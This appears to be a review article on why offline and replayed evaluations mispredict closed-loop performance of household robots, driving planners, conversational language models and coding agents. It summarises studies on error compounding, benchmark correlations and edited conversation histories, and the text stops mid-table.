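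The UItron figures are rough. The live tests used versions of the UItron agents that had been trained further with reinforcement learning, which could account for their whole improvement. This doesn't affect UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which came from another developer and improved the most. But Zeng and colleagues ran only 86 of the 109 tasks live, dropping those that couldn't run reliably because of, for example, automatic login problems. A language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each run had succeeded, and any failures it counted as successes would raise q. The three agents still ranked in the same order on both tests.

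### Robots that change the home and its residents

Household robots can also reach unrecorded situations by changing what people do. Patel and Chernova analyze two reasons why offline tests mispredict robots that move objects in anticipation of a person's needs. The robot's errors put the home into unfamiliar states, and its help changes what the person wants to do.

In Patel and Chernova's model of drifting states, described earlier, every error permanently raises the error rate. Let ε₀ be the starting rate and k the increase per error. With ε₀ = 0.01 and k = 0.99, a single error makes the robot err at every step from then on, which is the worst case of Ross and Bagnell. With k = 0.1, it takes ten errors to reach that point. These take about 127 steps on average, including 100 before the first error. Their theorem gives a time by which the robot will have started to err at every step, with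 a chosen probability. For these values and a probability of 95%, that time is about 16,900 steps, a large overestimate that arises because the proof ignores the rise in the error rate when it counts how long the errors take to accumulate.

F1 may have dropped in the simulated home partly because SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, the two systems described earlier, were retrained on the robots' own actions. In an additional experiment, the robots only watched until the last five days, so their training data contained none of their own actions. This helps to separate the effect of retraining from that of feedback during use. The resident followed a script and did not deliberately respond to the robot.

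| System | F1 on recorded households | F1 in the home, trained only on the resident's actions | F1 in the home, also trained on the robot's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.345 | 0.264 |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.009 | 0.296 |

SLaTe-PRO lost almost half of its score even without training on its own actions, and such training helped STREAK. Retraining is therefore not the main explanation for the gap.

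But drifting states may not explain all of the rest, because the offline and closed-loop scores are on different scales. Patel and Chernova tested an oracle, a robot that knows every future move and acts one time step ahead. With the scripted resident it scored only 0.651, because it couldn't anticipate several moves that fell within the same time step. If the same limit lowers every system's score in proportion, SLaTe-PRO's 0.634 on recorded households would correspond to about 0.41 in the home. On that rough calculation, the difference in scales accounts for more of the drop to 0.345 than drift does. STREAK's near-total failure is much harder to explain this way.

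The results also do not confirm that each error raises the error rate by a fixed amount. Patel and Chernova did not measure how the error rate changed during a run. They infer that errors compounded because the failures were large and differed greatly between households. A robot with a constant but high error rate on unfamiliar states could produce similar totals. There is more direct evidence on whether language models' error rates rise with their own mistakes.

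People may change their goals when a robot frees them from a task. Patel and Chernova give the example of someone who always makes a quick breakfast of scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. Once a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, this person has time to make a vegetable omelet instead. A robot that performs best on the recorded breakfasts won't fetch the vegetables. In general, the policy that is best for the recorded goals may not be best for the goals people adopt in response to the robot.

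The experiments don't test this argument. The simulated resident's goals came from recorded routines and stayed the same whatever the robot did, except that the version driven by a language model sometimes acted on a planned goal early.

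## Distance from a recorded path as a measure of driving

Driving has the longest series of paired offline and closed-loop scores, going back to 2018. A driving system's planner repeatedly outputs a trajectory, which is a list of positions that the car should reach over the next few seconds. The traditional offline score is displacement error, the average distance between these positions and the ones that a human driver reached in the recording:

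displacement error = (|q₁ − p₁| + |q₂ − p₂| + … + |q_N − p_N|) / N.

Here q₁ is the first planned position, p₁ is the recorded position at the same moment, and so on. Some benchmarks report this as the L2 error, and others measure only the distance at the last position.

### What the distance leaves out

Suppose two planners each have a displacement error of 0.2 meters on a recording of a car in the middle of its lane. One errs to the left and right in turn, and the other always errs to the right. Their scores are equal because the recorded car is in the middle at the start of every plan. When a planner is driving, each plan starts where the last one left the car. If the second planner drifts another 0.2 meters each time, a car with 0.85 meters to spare on each side crosses the line on the fifth plan. If it steers back toward the middle, the car stays in its lane. The recording never shows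 the car off-center, so displacement error can't measure whether the planner would correct its drift.

Averaging also hides when errors occur. A planner that brakes a second late for a pedestrian while driving at 10 meters per second might be 10 meters off the recorded path in one plan in a hundred and match it exactly in the rest. Its average error is 10 centimeters, the same as that of a harmless planner that is always 10 centimeters off.

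The formula also leaves out other road users. A half-meter deviation toward a cyclist counts the same as one toward an empty lane. If the recorded driver waited behind a parked truck, a planner that passes it safely gets a large error. If a planned lane change would force another driver to brake, the recording still shows that driver driving on without braking.

### Early studies

The studies from 2018 to 2023 are now mainly of historical interest because newer systems have surpassed the ones they tested. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 neural networks to steer a car in the CARLA driving simulator, with an automated expert controlling the speed. They compared each network's steering error on recordings of the expert with its success rate on trips through an unfamiliar town. The table gives the strength of the linear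 correlation between these two measures for the half of the models with the best offline scores.

| Offline measure | Recorded data | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Squared steering error | Front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared steering error | Front camera, with disturbances added to the expert's steering | 0.54 |
| Squared steering error | Three cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute steering error | Front camera | 0.61 |
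| Share of errors above a set fraction of the correct angle | Front camera | 0.64 |
| Errors in choosing left, straight or right | Front camera | 0.65 |

The disturbances and extra cameras improved coverage. The side cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resembled the view from a car facing the wrong way. Changing the error measure also helped. Adding up errors over successive steps should detect a lasting drift, but it did not help.

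Two of the networks had similar steering errors, but one completed most trips while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it mistimed a turn or went the wrong way. Codevilla and colleagues also checked, in 12 comparisons, whether offline scores could pick out the best of two to four training setups. Choosing by squared error found the best setup 6 times, and choosing by error relative to the correct angle found it 10 times. Choosing at random would have found it about 5 times.

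*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found a negative relation between open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan, which combines 1,300 hours of recorded driving with a simulator that turns parts of it into 15-second scenarios. Planners receive a map and the positions of other road users instead of camera images. The open-loop score rewards low displacement and heading errors over eight seconds. The closed-loop score rewards progress and comfort, and penalizes leaving the road or causing a collision. In the results below, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements.

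| Planner | Method | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules for following the car ahead | 38 | 76 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 rule-based options and picks the best | 44 | 93 |
| PlanCNN | Neural network without data on the car's own motion | 64 | 73 |
| Urban Driver | Neural network | 76 | 45 |
| GC-PGP | Neural network | 82 | 57 |
| PDM-Open | Small neural network that uses only the route and the car's recent motion | 86 | 50 |
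| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with later positions adjusted by a neural network | 84 | 93 |

For the first six planners, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.77. Adding PDM-Hybrid weakens it to −0.36, because PDM-Hybrid drives exactly like PDM-Closed but has an open-loop score 40 points higher. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan. PDM-Hybrid leaves those two seconds of PDM-Closed's plan unchanged and moves the later positions closer to what a human would do, which raises the open-loop score without affecting the driving.

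When Dauner and colleagues gave data on the car's recent motion to a version of PDM-Open that lacked the route, its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but its closed-loop score fell from 50 to 34. The recent motion in a recording is the human driver's and a good guide to what comes next, but when the planner is driving, it includes the planner's own errors, which the planner then extends.

PDM-Closed's score of 93 somewhat overstates how well it drives, because the planner chooses among its options with a formula much like nuPlan's closed-loop score. IDM doesn't have this advantage, yet it also drove better than all the neural networks.

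### Good scores without looking at the road

In the same year, two teams found that a planner can do well on nuScenes, a popular set of about 1,000 recorded scenes, without seeing the road. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on the car's past motion and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average displacement error was 0.29 meters, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a leading system that used cameras. Zhai and colleagues called their network an "impractical toy". The command revealed part of the recorded path, because it depended on whether the car would move more than two meters sideways in the next three seconds. Without the command, the network's error was 0.35 meters, still slightly lower than VAD's.

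Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, also removed the car's past path from the input and still got a displacement error of 0.35 meters from the car's current motion and the command. When they replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones, VAD could no longer detect any objects, but its displacement error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 meters. Halving the speed reported to VAD raised the error to 3.19 meters.

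One reason is that the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the nuScenes data. Another is that displacement error doesn't account for the edge of the road. The network without cameras did worse (2.93%) on Li and colleagues' measure of curb collisions than two camera-based systems, VAD (2.47%) and UniAD (1.59%).

Neither team tested its network in a closed loop. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested Zhai and colleagues' network this way on more varied scenes, where it had both the highest displacement error and the worst driving performance. Displacement error can therefore identify a planner that ignores its surroundings if the scenes are hard enough. But it didn't consistently rank UniAD and VAD in the same order as the driving test did.

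### Accurate forecasts and good driving

Many driving systems use a separate model to forecast where other road users will go, and developers usually judge these forecasts by displacement error too. In a forecasting competition run by the self-driving car company Waymo, the errors of the top 20 entries differ by only 8 centimeters. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested whether such differences matter by combining several forecasting models with two planners in 50 nuPlan scenarios where road users had to react to one another.

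The simple planner uses the most probable forecast, while the contingency planner prepares for several possible futures and delays choosing among them. The displacement error below is for the best of each model's six forecasts. The next column shows how far the predicted position for a given future moment shifts between successive forecasts, divided by speed. Driving scores run from 0 to 1.

| Forecasting model | Displacement error (m) | Shift between forecasts | Score with simple planner | Score with contingency planner |
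|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0 | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 | 3.18 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.88 | 2.70 | 0.693 | 0.836 |
| MTR | 0.94 | 2.61 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 | 2.82 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Autobot | 1.07 | 5.46 | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| Autobot-Mini | 1.18 | 6.13 | 0.580 | 0.805 |
| Simple motion rules (two versions) | 2.93 and 1.52 | 1.08 and 1.04 | 0.697 | 0.748 |

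The choice of planner affected driving more than the quality of the forecasts did. Even simple motion rules with the contingency planner performed as well as perfect forecasts with the simple planner. MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and a slightly higher displacement error, but it performed at least as well with either planner.

The planner also affected which offline measure was more informative. Among the six neural networks, the simple planner's score had a rank correlation of −0.90 with the shift between forecasts and −0.46 with displacement error. Negative correlations are expected because lower values of both measures are better. With the contingency planner, the correlations were −0.43 for the shift and −0.60 for displacement error. The simple planner has to keep changing its plan when the most probable forecast keeps changing. It also uses only that forecast, while displacement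 error is calculated for the best of six forecasts.

These correlations depend heavily on the two Autobot models, which did badly on both measures. The collision rates are also too uncertain to rank the models. With the contingency planner, the rate was 8% for MTR and 2% for MTR-Mini, a difference of only three collisions in 50 scenarios. Bouzidi and colleagues had the other road users repeat their recorded movements, so the study doesn't show how well forecasts work when other drivers react to the car.

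### Scoring the outcome of a plan

NAVSIM, a benchmark introduced in *NAVSIM* (2024), grades what would happen if the car followed a plan instead of measuring its distance from the human's path. The planner sees real sensor data once and outputs a four-second trajectory. A simulated car then follows this trajectory while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

N × D × (5T + 2C + 5P) / 12,

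where every term lies between 0 and 1. N is for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, D for staying on the road, T for keeping a safe distance in time from a collision, C for comfort and P for progress along the route. A plan that passes a parked truck safely, with a progress score of 0.8 and full marks otherwise, gets 0.92 even if the human driver waited. A plan that leaves the road gets zero, however close it is to the human's path.

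NAVSIM also leaves out scenes where a car could do well by keeping its speed and direction. On the remaining scenes, a network that used only the car's motion and a navigation command scored 65.6 out of 100, while systems with cameras scored about 84 and the human drivers scored 94.8. NAVSIM's score agreed better with nuPlan's closed-loop score than nuPlan's open-loop score did, both across all 151 planners and within each of the five types of planner.

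Because the planner acts only once, NAVSIM can't test whether it recovers from its own errors. Its second version adds a limited test of recovery, which *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) calls pseudo-simulation. This method uses the recordings to create images of each scene from positions a car might have reached after four seconds, up to 2 meters to either side of the human's path and at various distances along it.

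The planner makes a first plan from the real images and then a new plan from each set of artificial ones. The second-stage score is an average of the new plans' scores, each weighted in proportion to exp(−d²/(2 × 0.1)), where d is the distance between the new plan's starting position and the end of the first plan. If d is in meters, a plan that starts half a meter away gets 29% of the weight of one that starts exactly at the end, and a plan that starts a meter away gets less than 1%. The final score is the product of the two stages' scores. Other vehicles now react to the car, but the test can still run in parallel because the planner doesn't have to be in control continuously.

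Across 83 planners, this two-stage score had a linear correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for a single stage and almost none for displacement error. The two scores agree partly because both tests reward similar things, such as avoiding collisions and making progress. The comparison didn't test the artificial images, since all 83 planners received exact positions and maps instead.

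The test of recovery also has gaps. Cao and colleagues discard starting positions in which the car has already left the road or hit something. The weights on the prepared positions always add up to one, so a planner that goes somewhere far from all of them is still scored on recovery from places it wouldn't have reached.

Researchers now often report such scores alongside closed-loop results. For example, *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) uses both NAVSIM's second version and HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from real images. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes NAVSIM scores as proxy evidence that can't replace closed-loop tests.

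### How much a correlation of 0.90 shows

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published NAVSIM scores with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in CARLA. Bench2Drive's driving score multiplies the share of a route the car completes by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle. Eight systems had results on both benchmarks.

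| System | NAVSIM score | Collision avoidance (N) | Progress (P) | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
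| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation between driving scores and scores on the first version of NAVSIM is 0.90, although the abstract mentions the second version. For displacement error, Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 across seven systems, but the figures they list give −0.14. With so few systems, neither of these two values is distinguishable from zero.

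Eight systems are also too few to estimate the higher correlation precisely. Fisher's transformation, a standard approximation, converts 0.90 to ½·ln(1.90/0.10), or 1.47, with a standard error of 1/√(8 − 3), or 0.45. Taking 1.96 standard errors on either side and converting back gives a 95% interval from about 0.53 to 0.98. The calculation treats the systems as independent, but some come from overlapping teams, so the true interval is probably wider.

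The two benchmarks rank 3 of the 28 pairs of systems in opposite orders. SafeDrive has a higher NAVSIM score than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 but a lower driving score, and the top two systems, DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2, are also reversed. Among the five systems with the best NAVSIM scores, the rank correlation is only 0.60. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since a system's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs and most of the published figures come from single runs.

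Offline scores can be more reliable within one family of models. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study in which closed-loop failures fell predictably with offline error as the team increased training data and computing power. The relationship did not hold across different designs. Scaling up may improve both measures, as adding demonstrations did for Cowling's robot policies, so even within a family the relationship doesn't show that offline error can distinguish between models of the same size.

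### Why progress predicted better than collision avoidance

Of the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress had the highest rank correlation with the driving score, at 0.83, while collision avoidance had only 0.45. One reason is that the systems' collision avoidance scores barely differed, ranging from 97.8 to 99.5, while their progress scores ranged from 78.7 to 91.3. When all the systems almost always avoid collisions in a four-second test, their scores are of little use for predicting which will crash on a longer drive.

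The difference also depends heavily on SafeDrive, which was the best at avoiding collisions but only fifth in driving. Without it, the correlation for collision avoidance rises to 0.67 and the one for progress to 0.89. Progress alone puts 5 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 3 for the full NAVSIM score, so it isn't a good replacement.

Wang and colleagues suggest that cautious driving has little effect on a score over four seconds but lowers it a lot over a whole route, where a slow car may miss a green light, wait for the next one and eventually run out of time. They attribute SafeDrive's low driving score to timeouts and to a rule that multiplies the score by 0.70 each time a car drives too slowly. But they also say the results use a version of the Bench2Drive rules that reports slow driving separately and allows more time. Under those rules, the slow-driving penalty can't explain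 SafeDrive's result, and timeouts are less likely to. The choice of rules matters, since Hydra-NeXt scores 73.9 under this version and 65.9 under the stricter one. SafeDrive's caution could still have kept it from finishing some routes, for instance by getting it stuck waiting for a gap in traffic, but the published averages don't show whether this happened.

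## Language models that read their own earlier outputs

A driving planner changes its later inputs by moving a car, but a language model can do so just by answering, because a chat program adds each answer to the text the model reads before the next one. A conversation is therefore a feedback loop even if the user follows a script. With a scripted user, the only unknown is how the model's answers depend on the conversation history, and a tester can vary that history freely.

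The simplest assumption is that a model's earlier answers don't affect its accuracy on later steps. If it gets each step right with a constant probability p, it completes t steps without an error with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate that this probability falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. A model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error at p = 0.99, and 693 steps at p = 0.999.

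Suppose the error rate at each turn is 0.01 + 0.79 × w, where w is the share of earlier answers that were wrong. The chance of 100 turns without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, because w stays at zero until the first error. But the average error rate across runs climbs to about 3.5% by turn 100 and keeps rising slowly toward 4.8%. Agent B in the two-rate model has the same long-run rate but gets close to it within about 20 steps, because its error rate depends only on its last step. The formula pᵗ can therefore correctly predict the share of runs without errors and still miss a steady decline in accuracy in the other runs.

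### A running sum with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues use the term "self-conditioning" for a model's tendency to make more errors after its own earlier errors. To measure it, they gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user named one word, and the model had to add the word's number to a running total and reply with the new total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

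All but the two smallest of seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have done so in 86% of them.

Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An early mistake therefore didn't automatically make later turns wrong, but accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation went on. The growing length of the text or the errors in it could have caused this decline. To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

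Accuracy fell both because the history grew longer and because it contained errors. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. The effect of length was smaller in larger models, but the effect of errors was not. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but still got worse as errors increased. An offline test on correct histories would not have detected this decline.

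Removing old turns from the context improved accuracy. The task allows this because each new total depends only on the last total and the new word. Asking the models to check their previous answer before continuing worked less well. It helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled up their context and accuracy collapsed sooner.

Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed agent runs on three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough, since an agent may repeat a mistake because the task is still hard rather than because the mistake is in its history.

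### Models that reason before answering

When Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason before answering, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. The history contained the earlier answers but not the reasoning behind them, and the models' new reasoning didn't refer to the earlier answers. The models could ignore those answers because the user's messages contained every word needed to recompute the sum.

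Reasoning is less effective when the history contains a whole wrong argument. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models hard problems together with a wrong solution, and told them to check the solution before writing their own. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution |
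|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5 | 86.0 | 83.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7 | 17.5 |

Qwen3-32B lost 16 points, although it belongs to the family that ignored wrong totals in the running sum. On an arithmetic puzzle, the solutions that models wrote after seeing a wrong one resembled it in structure more than the solutions they wrote without seeing it. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. The two strongest models lost only two or three points, which could be chance with 60 problems.

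The wrong solutions came from a few open models, so most of the tested models were reading another model's mistakes. But Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own solution. Its accuracy fell from round to round, while a majority vote among independent attempts became more accurate as the number of attempts grew.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) tests whether a model's accuracy on a problem with no errors in the context predicts its accuracy on the same problem when its earlier turns contain two wrong answers. On a set of spatial reasoning problems, each attempted 50 times, the rank correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. For GPT-4.1, knowing which problems it normally solves therefore barely helps predict which it would still solve after the errors. These figures don't measure how much the errors lower accuracy, because a correlation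 can also be low when a model does about equally well on most problems.

### Requirements that arrive one at a time

In conversation, people often add requirements as they go. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, introduced a way to test this by splitting a complete instruction into pieces, called shards. A second language model plays the user and reveals at most one shard per turn. One example asks how long a boy needs to end up with 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour but two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before receiving the shard about melting will give 3 hours, and must then abandon that answer to reach the correct one, 5 hours.

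Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower in such sharded conversations than with the full instruction. When Laban and Hayashi put all the shards in one message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the shards wasn't the main problem. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. The best runs got only slightly worse, but the gap between a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points.

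Laban and Hayashi found that models often answer too early and then rely on those answers. But a sharded conversation is also longer than a single message and spreads the requirements over several turns, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of the drop in performance comes from the model's own answers.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, isolated the effect of a model's own earlier answers on its final answer. They ran 627 sharded instructions with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They then replayed the user's messages word for word, but replaced every answer before the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write the final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, this raised the average score by 0.027 on a 0-to-1 scale (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041).

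Sharding had lowered scores by about 0.19 on average, and replacing the models' earlier answers with neutral text recovered roughly a seventh of that loss. Those answers may have caused more than a seventh of it, because the replacement also removed answers that would have helped. The replacement raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that required calling functions and lowered them by 0.133 on programming tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.149 lower overall without its earlier answers, while the other four models scored higher. On the four kinds of task that are marked right or wrong, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

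The shorter history alone could have caused the improvement. To test this, Li and colleagues selected a smaller set of conversations and repeated the neutral word until it matched the length of each original answer. In the 264 conversations with usable results, scores rose by 0.068 with the long filler and by 0.069 with the single word. Shortening therefore can't explain the gain, so the content of the answers mattered.

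### Replacing one answer at a time

To find out which answers mattered, Li and colleagues chose 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the full instruction. They replaced one earlier answer at a time and had the model rewrite its later answers to the same recorded user messages. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score. Averaged over conversations, 31.5% of replacements improved the score, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% lowered it. The result was almost unrelated to how close the replaced answer was to the end of the conversation.

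The 63.7% figure overstates how often a single answer caused a conversation to go badly. Li and colleagues selected conversations that had gone badly and tried about six replacements in each, so some would have gone better on a second attempt even without a replacement. If each attempt had a 15% chance of improving the score by luck, six independent attempts would produce at least one improvement in 62% of conversations. Luck did affect some results. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the replacements that had made the most difference, only 43 had the same kind of effect (better, worse or none) in all three runs, even with the models set to minimize randomness.

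*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tests how passages in a model's earlier answers affect its last answer. The experiment removed 111 of these passages, one at a time, from 30 sharded conversations and generated the last turn many times with and without each passage. The average effect on accuracy was only 2 percentage points. Removing a passage changed accuracy by at least 25 points in 16 cases, compared with about nine expected from random variation alone, so some passages do strongly affect later answers, though more than half of the apparent cases could be noise.

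### When the model needs its earlier answers

Deleting a model's earlier answers is safe only if the user's messages contain everything the model needs for its next answer. *Agentic Context Management* compares sharded tasks, which meet this condition, with a customer-service test in which the agent calls tools to diagnose phone problems. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed successfully. The sharded conversations came from a pool chosen for difficulty, so the results may overstate the benefit of deletion.

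| Model | Sharded tasks, full history | Sharded tasks, model's answers deleted | Customer service, full history | Customer service, model's answers deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4 | 74.5 | 68.4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.3 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 60.4 | 68.2 | 78.9 | 0 |

Deleting the agent's messages also deleted its tool results, so the agent repeated the same lookups until it ran out of steps. On a full set of 107 database tasks, deletion raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 56.1% to 69.2%, so the benefit on sharded tasks doesn't depend entirely on choosing hard cases.

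Even within one task, some parts of an answer depend on earlier answers much more than others. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a list of 400 records without reasoning. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code in capitals, add two numbers and recognize codes it had already seen. Serval scored these parts separately.

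Left alone, the model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one of the model's recorded counts by 10, around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When Serval added a reminder of the true count before every message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

The result depends on how a tester defines an error. The model's count was wrong at every step after the change, but the model added one correctly each time, so it made no further errors by the standard Sinha and colleagues applied to the running sum. The persistent wrong count is therefore not evidence of self-conditioning in their sense. A mistake carried forward by correct arithmetic can still make a task fail, so a tester needs to score both the count and the addition at each step.

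Irrelevant text had a similarly uneven effect. When Serval inserted a block of it before each record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs. Its error rate on copying and adding showed no clear change, although the uncertainty was wide enough to allow an increase of about 60%. A single score for the whole line would have hidden this difference. The experiment covers one small model and one artificial task, so it can't show which abilities fail first in other agents.

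### Histories that are already correct

Giving a model a correct history shows how well it would do if it had made no earlier mistakes. Sun, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *OmniAssistBench* with open models that assist a user during a video, for example by naming the next step in a recipe. Before each turn, they replaced all the model's earlier answers with correct ones. Scores on some tasks improved, but often not by much. The models quickly copied the brief style of the correct answers but failed to connect the content of those answers with the video.

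The best of these models scored only 51 out of 100 on the whole benchmark, and some could keep at most a few minutes of video in their context. In the two-rate model, e0 was already high, which left less room for e1 to exceed it. Correcting the history matters most for a model that rarely errs before its first mistake. The video was also fixed, so a bad answer never changed what the user did.

Even a good conversation history can make a model's answers worse. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) gave models conversations of up to eight turns in which GPT-4 had written all the earlier answers. Each final request made sense on its own, so they could compare a model's answers to it with and without the preceding conversation. A judging model preferred the answer given with the conversation in 47.6% of cases for GPT-5.2, 42.0% for GPT-4.1 and 34.0% for Olmo 3.1 32B, where 50% would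 mean no difference. Qwen3-8B did better with the conversation, at 53.2%. Since the tested models had not written the earlier answers, their own errors can't explain the losses.

An answer can also influence the next one without being wrong. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) places a "Yes" or "No" in the model's previous turn and measures how this changes the odds of its answer to a different question. A test that only compares histories with and without errors would miss this influence.

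### From edited histories to ordinary use

Experiments with edited histories can show how a model responds to a given history, but only ordinary runs can show how often that history occurs. Suppose the experiments show that a model is right 99% of the time after a correct history and 60% of the time when half of its earlier answers are wrong. If 1% of its turns in ordinary runs follow such a bad history and the rest follow a correct one, its average accuracy is 98.6%. If 20% do, its average accuracy is 91.2%.

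In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on ordinary use, from logs of real conversations with ChatGPT. They had GPT-5.2 write new answers in 150 conversations and used a second model to look for harmful carry-over, such as a repeated false fact or an old instruction that the user had since changed. The second model flagged 104 of 729 answers (14.3%), spread across 59 of the conversations.

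Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier answers in the conversations behind the 96 answers with the three most common kinds of carry-over, using random encyclopedia passages of the same length. When GPT-5.2 answered again, none of the 96 problems reappeared. This supports the view that the content of the earlier answers caused the problems. But some problems might have disappeared on any second attempt, and a judge looking for carried-over material has little to find when the earlier answers are unrelated passages.

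Despite the 14.3% rate, deleting every earlier answer from a chat would not necessarily make users better off. Answers written without the model's earlier ones were often slightly lower in quality, while replacing each earlier answer with a one-sentence summary often worked at least as well as keeping it in full. About 36% of user messages made sense without any history, which limits how far an old mistake can spread, but in sharded conversations nearly every message depends on the ones before it.

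In all these replays, the user's messages stay the same whatever the model writes. A live user told that 60 snowballs will take 3 hours might immediately point out that the answer ignores melting, or might trust it and move on. The error would last longer in the second case, so even a precise estimate of how the model responds to a recorded conversation doesn't determine its error rate with a live user.

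## Replaying records: when it fails and when it forecasts well

A coding agent's environment responds to it even more directly than a live user does, because each command can change the files the agent reads next. Replaying a recorded run leaves out these responses. Two 2026 studies reached seemingly opposite conclusions about how much this matters. In one, recorded runs were a very poor guide to what a coding agent would do after a change of model. In the other, OpenAI used recorded conversations to forecast how often its new models would misbehave, and most of the forecasts were fairly close.

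### Forking a coding agent's run

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) studies routers, programs that save money by sending each request to the cheapest model able to handle it. Router benchmarks usually collect every model's answer to every question once, then score a router by looking up the answers from the models it chose. This works for single questions, because the question is the same whichever model answers it. But some newer routers switch models partway through an agent's run, and the stored answers don't reflect how a switch changes the rest of the run.

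To measure those changes, Gonuguntla forked recorded runs at two points, 30% and 70% of the way through each run. The agents used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, and had up to 50 steps to fix real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark. For each fork, Gonuguntla started a fresh copy of the environment and re-executed the recorded commands up to that point. Then either the other model (a swap) or the original model (a control) received the recorded history and continued live.

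The controls are necessary because a model may not repeat its own run, even when it always chooses the most probable next token. Small numerical differences in how a server processes requests can change one token and then everything that follows. The rebuilt environments are unlikely to have caused differences, since 707 of 708 forks reproduced the recorded return code of every command.

| Model before and after the fork | Point of fork | Later actions changed | Replayed states still valid |
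|---|---|---|---|
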